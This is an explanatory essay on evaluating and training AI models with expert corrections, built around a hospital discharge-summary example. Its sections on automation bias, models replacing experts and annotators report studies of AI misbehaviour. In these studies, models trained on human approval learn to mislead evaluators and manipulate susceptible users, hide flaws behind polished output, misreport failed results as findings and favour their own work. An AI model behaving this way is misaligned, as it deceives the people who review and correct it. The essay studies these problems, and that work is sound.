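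Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses tasks from 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are as of 9 November and come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other scores come from Cognition's October launch.

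| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | Not given |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

These percentages are average scores, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Since no change can score above 100% and every blocked change scores 0, Fable 5.2 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts, and probably in more. Software and language models apply the stored criteria to each attempt without a maintainer's review, so the score is a prediction of the maintainer's decision.

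Reviewers frequently found subtle flaws in the code that the project had originally merged, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from that code. In one case, an AI agent discovered a security hole. A hospital that treats every signed summary as a correct answer should expect some of those summaries to have flaws too.

Models also struggle to meet expert standards in other work. Hong reports that none of the six models performed Epoch AI's tasks at the level the group expects of its employees.

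### Keeping test records out of training

Cognition doesn't plan to publish the FrontierCode tasks, because models could then train on them. Models had already trained on SWE-bench Verified tasks, which was the other reason OpenAI gave for abandoning that benchmark.

A hospital can easily make the same mistake with its own archive. If the metoprolol record is in both the training data and the test, the model can pass by reproducing the dose from training. Splitting the records at random doesn't fully prevent this, because one patient may have several summaries with the same medication list. Putting all of a patient's records on one side of the split is safer. A rule in the prompt can also leak the answer, so the hospital shouldn't write rules from corrections that it uses for testing.

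Even a private test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers try 50 versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead will be luck. They could move some test records into the training set every few months and replace them with new ones.

### Why the archive gives the wrong error rate

Doctors can't read every draft closely, so a hospital might send them only the ones that software flags as doubtful. The software could flag a draft because an LLM judge gave it a low score, because the model wrote a different dose on a second attempt, or because doctors had corrected similar drafts before. Flagging should also depend on how much harm an error could do. A doctor should see a draft with a 5% chance of a wrong dose of a blood thinner before one with a 50% chance of a clumsy sentence.

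Suppose that the model drafts 1,000 summaries and the software flags 200 of them. Experts review those and correct errors in 60, or 30%. For the other 800, the hospital has a doctor check 100 chosen at random, and the doctor finds errors in 5 of them. That suggests about 40 errors among the 800. The overall error rate is then:

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%

Estimating the error rate from the archive of reviewed drafts would have given 30%, which is too high because the software picked the drafts most likely to be wrong. Counting every unreviewed draft as correct would have given 6%, which is too low. The audit also shows that the software caught only 60 of about 100 errors.

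A better flagging system raises the archive's correction rate even when the model hasn't changed. If the system found 80 errors among its 200 drafts instead of 60, the rate would rise from 30% to 40%. If the hospital trained the system only on reviewed drafts, the training data would contain no examples of the errors the system had missed, so it might keep missing them.

Because the audit in this example is small, finding five errors in 100 drafts is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%, which puts the overall rate between 7% and 15%. Checking 400 unflagged drafts over a longer period and finding 20 errors would narrow the range for the overall rate to between about 8.5% and 12%. Detecting rare but serious errors requires much larger audits. If one summary in 1,000 contains a tenfold overdose, an audit of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time.

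To keep the audit fair, the doctor shouldn't know whether the software flagged a draft, so the hospital should mix in some flagged ones. It should also store each draft's chance of selection. Every flagged draft had a chance of 1 and counts once, while each unflagged draft in the audit had a chance of 1 in 8 and counts eight times. This gives 60 + 5 × 8 = 100 errors, and the calculation still works if the hospital later changes how many drafts it flags.

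A hospital should keep its random audits, because without them it can't tell whether its flagging system works. It will be tempted to cut them first, since they use expert time on drafts that are mostly fine.

### Watching the edit rate

The share of drafts that doctors change is available every day without extra work, so it can give an early warning of problems. But if doctors review 200 drafts a week and usually correct 30%, chance alone will move the weekly figure between about 24% and 36%, so a hospital that investigated every three-point rise would waste a lot of time.

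A real change may have nothing to do with the model. The ward may have admitted sicker patients, or a new doctor may dislike abbreviations. It helps to count clinical corrections separately from style changes, and to compare the same doctors and kinds of patient over time.

A falling correction rate can be more worrying than a rising one, because it may mean that reviewers are missing more errors. Suppose that 10% of draft summaries contain an error and doctors catch 80% of those, so they correct 8% of drafts. As they come to trust the model, they read less carefully and catch only half. The correction rate falls to 5%, which makes the model look better, but the share of summaries that reach patients with an error rises from 2% to 5%. Only a second, careful reading of a random sample would reveal the missed errors. Cursor's experience with Composer is another reason to track more than corrections,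 since a model can also avoid them by attempting less.

### When experts change their standards

All of these methods compare a model with experts' verdicts, but the experts' standards also change. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after studying nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic graders. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out those criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

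In March, a doctor might accept any summary with the right dose. By June, after seeing several summaries in which the model chose between two conflicting documents without saying so, the doctor might also require summaries to mention such conflicts. If the archive stores only "accepted" and "corrected", an LLM judge that applies the June standard will seem to disagree with the doctor about the March drafts, and the model will seem to have become worse in June.

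To prevent this confusion, each verdict needs a date, the reviewer's name or code, and the versions of the model and written guidelines. The hospital can then limit its model comparisons to verdicts made under the same guidelines. It can also ask the doctor to grade 50 of the March drafts again without seeing the old verdicts. If the doctor now rejects 15 that passed before, the standard has probably changed, although some of the reversals may just be inconsistency. Having the doctor grade a few recent drafts twice would show how much inconsistency to expect.

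The old verdicts should stay in the archive beside the new ones. FrontierCode's version numbers serve the same purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, and without the version numbers, a reader might think the model had gotten worse.

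## How far expert correction can be scaled

Even a hospital that keeps perfect records depends on the people who make the corrections. Doctors have little time, miss errors, and disagree about what needs changing. They may never have agreed to train a model. More money would buy more of their time, but it wouldn't remove the other three limits.

### Counting the hours

The time an expert needs varies widely with the task. In the studies described earlier, experts took about 7 minutes to edit a paragraph, 18 to judge one edit to a hospital summary and 50 to critique some code. The table applies these times to the invented hospital whose model drafts 2,000 summaries a week. It assumes pay of $35 an hour, roughly what Nieman Lab reported in February 2025 for journalists working on Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI models.

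| Time per draft | Hours per week | Full-time reviewers | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 233 | 6 | $8,200 |
| 18 minutes | 600 | 15 | $21,000 |
| 50 minutes | 1,667 | 42 | $58,300 |

The middle row probably fits a hospital best, though checking a whole summary could take longer than judging one edit. Doctors also cost much more than $35 an hour. The hospital already pays them to read and sign each summary, but not to spend 18 minutes doing so.

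Experts cannot check every request to a popular product. Cursor's Tab feature handles over 400 million requests a day. Spending one minute on one in every 10,000 would take 667 hours a day, or 83 experts working eight-hour shifts.

Corrections also become more expensive as the model improves. If 10% of summaries contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of those, they find one error per 12.5 summaries. At 18 minutes per summary, each correction takes 3.75 hours and costs $131. If the error rate falls to 1%, each correction takes 37.5 hours and costs $1,313. Patients benefit from the better model, but the hospital gets a tenth as many training examples for the same money.

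Software that flags doubtful drafts helps reviewers find errors faster. If 30% of the flagged drafts contain an error, reviewers spend 75 minutes per correction. Errors in unflagged drafts go unseen, however, unless the hospital also audits some of those drafts at random. Stand-in judges trained on experts' critiques get more use out of each expert judgement, but the large savings reported earlier came from experiments in which a model took the expert's place.

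A better model also produces more work that needs no correction. An MIT study found that models mostly met minimum standards and still needed a person to refine their work (Fortune, April 2026). Models have improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

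Whether this saves experts any time depends on how much more people use the models. Raising the success rate from 15.8% to 41.3% reduces the number of projects that fall short from about 84 in every 100 to about 59. But if cheaper and better work leads people to commission twice as many projects, about 117 of those 200 will fall short, which is more than before.

### Errors that reviewers don't see

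Experts can't correct an error they don't notice, and an AI's suggestion can make errors harder to notice. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

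In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients, some with deliberate errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. In a correction log, each of those drafts would look like one that a doctor had approved. The study was a simulation with no real patients, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual, or more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

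Training on such approvals can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Some judged answers to questions about a long text, where the models were trained with either a general or a task-specific reward model. Others judged short programs. The table shows how much more often people approved answers after training, and how often their verdicts were wrong.

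| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. On questions with the task-specific reward, people misjudged the answers more than half the time. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but training made them more likely to produce whatever people approved, including errors people couldn't see.

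The researchers also trained models on a more accurate reward, and these models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. The problem was therefore mainly what the training rewarded. More time would probably have helped too, but a doctor signing summaries at the end of a shift may have even less than 3 minutes for each.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues later trained models on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them, and treated the others normally. A spot check of typical conversations could easily miss this.

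Newer models still produce work that looks better than it is. In a Remote Labor Index architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no textures, but a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D file. The Decoder describes a similar pattern in AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects whose information is scattered over thousands of emails, chats and transcripts. Weaker models miss whole files, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a reader would notice only by combining several documents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks.

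As models improve and obvious errors disappear, two minutes of expert reading will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. For example, a crude model might write a hospital summary with no medication list, which any doctor will notice. A better model might include a neat list based on an old clinic letter, and the doctor would have to open the ward list to find the error.

To resist automation bias, the doctor could write down the doses before seeing the draft, although this would lose much of the time the draft was meant to save. The hospital could also plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many its doctors find. If they find 30 out of 50, the hospital should assume that the approved drafts in its archive contain many missed errors, and give those approvals little weight in training.

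### When the model is better than the reviewer

An expert's correction can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Imagine a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, on which the model is right 95% of the time and the doctor 90%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 14% of cases:

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

The model is right in 68% of these disagreements (0.095/0.14). If the doctor's answer always replaced the model's, accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%, and the log would record every change as a correction.

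The disagreements are still useful. The model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the doctor disagrees with it in 4.5%Points of those, so the disagreements contain 90% of its errors. If the hospital has a second expert review the 14% of cases where doctor and model disagree, it can find most of the model's errors. The doctor's answer is then a reason to look again, and the later evidence (another scan, a specialist's opinion) becomes the training target. This works poorly if doctor and model tend to make the same errors, because they will rarely disagree about them.

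However good the model becomes, the doctor may still know things that it doesn't, such as what the patient wants.

AI can also help people judge answers they couldn't check alone. OpenAI's contractors caught more bugs with CriticGPT's help than without it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, reports a stronger result. People had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they were not allowed to read. Two copies of a language model that had read the story each argued for a different answer, and could support their arguments with quotations that software had checked. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

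That is a large gain, and the reviewers knew less than the models. But every question had one right answer, and the evidence for it was in the story. A debate about the metoprolol dose would work in much the same way, with the debaters quoting the ward list and the letter. A debate about whether a frail patient should take the drug at all might not, since both sides could quote sound evidence.

The Center for AI Safety has tested adding a separate "critic" agent before human review. The critic opens the files an AI agent has produced and requests changes until it approves them or the budget runs out, which the organisation found improved the results. Human reviewers then have fewer faults to deal with, though the remaining faults are ones the critic missed.

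### What averaging destroys

When two experts disagree, one may have made a mistake, or both may have good reasons. Experts other than the clinicians and writers described earlier also disagree. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, experts in the same field agreed with each other on about 71% of comparisons between two pieces of work.

A hospital can estimate how much of this is carelessness by giving doctors some drafts a second time. For example, two doctors disagree on 30% of drafts, and each reverses their own verdict on 10% of the drafts they see again. If they held the same view of every draft, slips alone would make them disagree 10% of the time. If they held opposite views, they would disagree 90% of the time. Let v be the share of drafts on which their settled views differ:

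0.9v + 0.1(1 − v) = 0.30, so v = 0.25

They therefore hold different views on a quarter of the drafts, and most of their disagreement isn't carelessness.

Some of those differences are errors. If two doctors disagree about a dose because one relied on the clinic letter, showing both the ward list should settle it. If they have seen the same documents, heard each other's reasons and still disagree, the difference is probably legitimate. For example, one may think that a summary should mention every conflict between documents, while the other thinks that family doctors stop reading long summaries.

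Reward models usually treat all disagreement as noise around a single correct score. Suppose that 60% of verdicts favour a short summary over a long one. The Bradley–Terry model described earlier turns this into a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The difference is the same whether every doctor is nearly indifferent and picks the short one six times in ten, or 60% of doctors always want the short one and 40% always want the long one. A model that always writes short summaries would be workable for everyone in the first case, but in the second it would give 40% of the doctors a draft they will rewrite every time. The developer can't tell the two cases apart if the reviewers' identities have been removed from the data.

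Pooling can also produce a winner that most people rank lower than another option. Take three ways of handling the two conflicting documents:

- A: use the ward list and don't mention the letter.
- B: use the ward list and mention the letter.
- C: leave the dose blank and ask the doctor to confirm it.

Suppose 60% of doctors rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would therefore give B the highest score, although most doctors prefer A. Without option C, which no doctor ranks first, A would have won. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, shows that this is a general property of standard preference learning, which effectively counts an option's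 wins against all the alternatives.

B may well be the best choice here, because a family doctor who still has the old letter needs to know that it is out of date. But the hospital should choose B for that reason, not because somebody happened to include C in the comparisons.

If the records contain a code for each reviewer, the developer can easily look for groups of doctors who consistently want different things and let each group have its own style. Filtering out personal edits before training, as discussed earlier, removes individual tastes but does not show which of them many colleagues share. When a disagreement affects the patient's treatment, the hospital needs somebody responsible to decide, and no way of combining scores can replace that decision.

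### When annotators use AI

A judgement recorded as an expert's may have come from another model. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors have dismissed several of them for using AI in their work. One contractor said that people lose their jobs over it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches.

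Other contractors check the work for signs that AI was used, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. According to an internal document, detection software is unreliable and these reviewers should not use it. They should also not tell the suspected person what raised the suspicion. Nobody has published how often these reviewers are right. People who write quickly or in a plain, repetitive style could lose their jobs by mistake, and people who use AI carefully probably go unnoticed.

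A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A small amount of this does limited damage. If honest reviewers prefer the better answer 90% of the time and a tenth of all reviewers click at random, the better answer wins 86% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If that tenth always picks the answer they think is worse, the better answer wins 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

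AI-written verdicts may do more harm than sabotage on the same scale, because their errors are correlated. If many contractors paste their tasks into one popular chatbot, its preferences will look like a consensus among independent experts. Requiring three people to agree, as some developers do, would then confirm the chatbot's errors instead of removing them.

Dismissing contractors deals only with those who are caught. One who was dismissed said they "felt no joy in the work" and had wanted a boost. Paying for fewer, longer reviews might reduce the temptation, but I know of no evidence either way.

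### Who agreed to the recording

Many of the people whose judgement trains AI models took the work because they needed the money. In June 2026, the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiled four freelance journalists. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts and tracing how its chatbot, Grok, came to make up facts. Bettina Blass wrote the rules that a German start-up's tool follows to turn press releases into news articles. Two of the four earned more from this work than from journalism, and the other two usually earned less.

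All four had chosen the work but still had doubts about it. Khan wondered whether she was helping to make something that would replace her, and when her contract ended, she was competing with AI as a freelancer. Four people can't represent a whole profession, but their accounts suggest that a signed contract is weak evidence that people understood how their corrections would be used, or could afford to refuse.

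Employees may have even less choice. In April 2026, Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company argued that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and promised not to use the data for anything else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that it would grant every request.

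Meta's promise about how it would use the data couldn't prevent a leak. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June that the company was pausing the programme because sensitive data had become visible to the whole company. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described the programme as suspended in September.

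Keystroke logs capture far more than corrections, including private messages and abandoned drafts. A tool that stores only the AI's draft and the signed version would expose much less, but employers could still use that record to monitor staff. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Researchers also found that common monitoring programs had shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

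If a hospital used its correction log to rank doctors by speed, the doctors would have a reason to sign drafts unread, and ranking them by the number of errors found would give them a reason to make pointless edits. Keeping the log away from managers therefore protects the training data as well as the doctors.

Ownership is separate from consent. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs, and contractors often sign over their rights. So the doctor probably doesn't own the corrected metoprolol line, and the hospital's contract with the software company determines whether that company may train on it. In Europe, data-protection regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because refusing could harm them. Employers there usually need another legal basis.

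Patient privacy is a concern no matter who owns the text. A full correction record includes the ward list and the clinic letter, and deleting the patient's name may not hide their identity when the rest describes a rare illness and the date of an operation. Chatbots have the same problem. Cox writes that hundreds of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain personal information. A hospital can reduce the risk by training inside its own systems, limiting who can open the records and setting a date for deleting them. Deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so permission has to come before training.

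### Letting models replace the experts

Even if experts are slow, miss errors and disagree, Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work suggest that it would be premature to have a strong model make the corrections instead. The work ranges from graphic design to planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have sent every one of those outputs back for revision if a person had submitted it.

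The errors were often errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the length of the tested models' answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models. If it were used as a reviewer, it might approve the same mistake in someone else's work.

Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% by November, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. No model met the employee standard, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

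A model's preference for its own writing is a serious problem for correction records. If the model that wrote the metoprolol draft judges whether its own line or the doctor's is better, it may choose its own. The preference pair then marks the faulty line as preferred, and DPO makes that line more likely. More capable models may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

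A model from another company wouldn't be judging its own text, but it could still pass too much work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate for four older models matched that of human reviewers. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two versions, but it couldn't show whether either was good enough to use.

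The best evidence for replacing experts comes from tasks with a measurable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't help. But the methods were scored on benchmarks, so the result didn't depend on the agents' opinion of their own work or on the judgment of a tired reviewer.

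AI models can't always do research successfully, even when the results can be measured. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and such false claims are a good reason not to rely on a model's report of its own success.

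In a discharge summary, software can compare a dose with the ward list, so a model could safely make many corrections of that kind. Deciding whether the summary omits something the family doctor needs takes judgement, and a model's approval is much weaker evidence there. Tasks can be handed over one at a time, as Epoch AI has done with basic chart-making. It dropped the task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.
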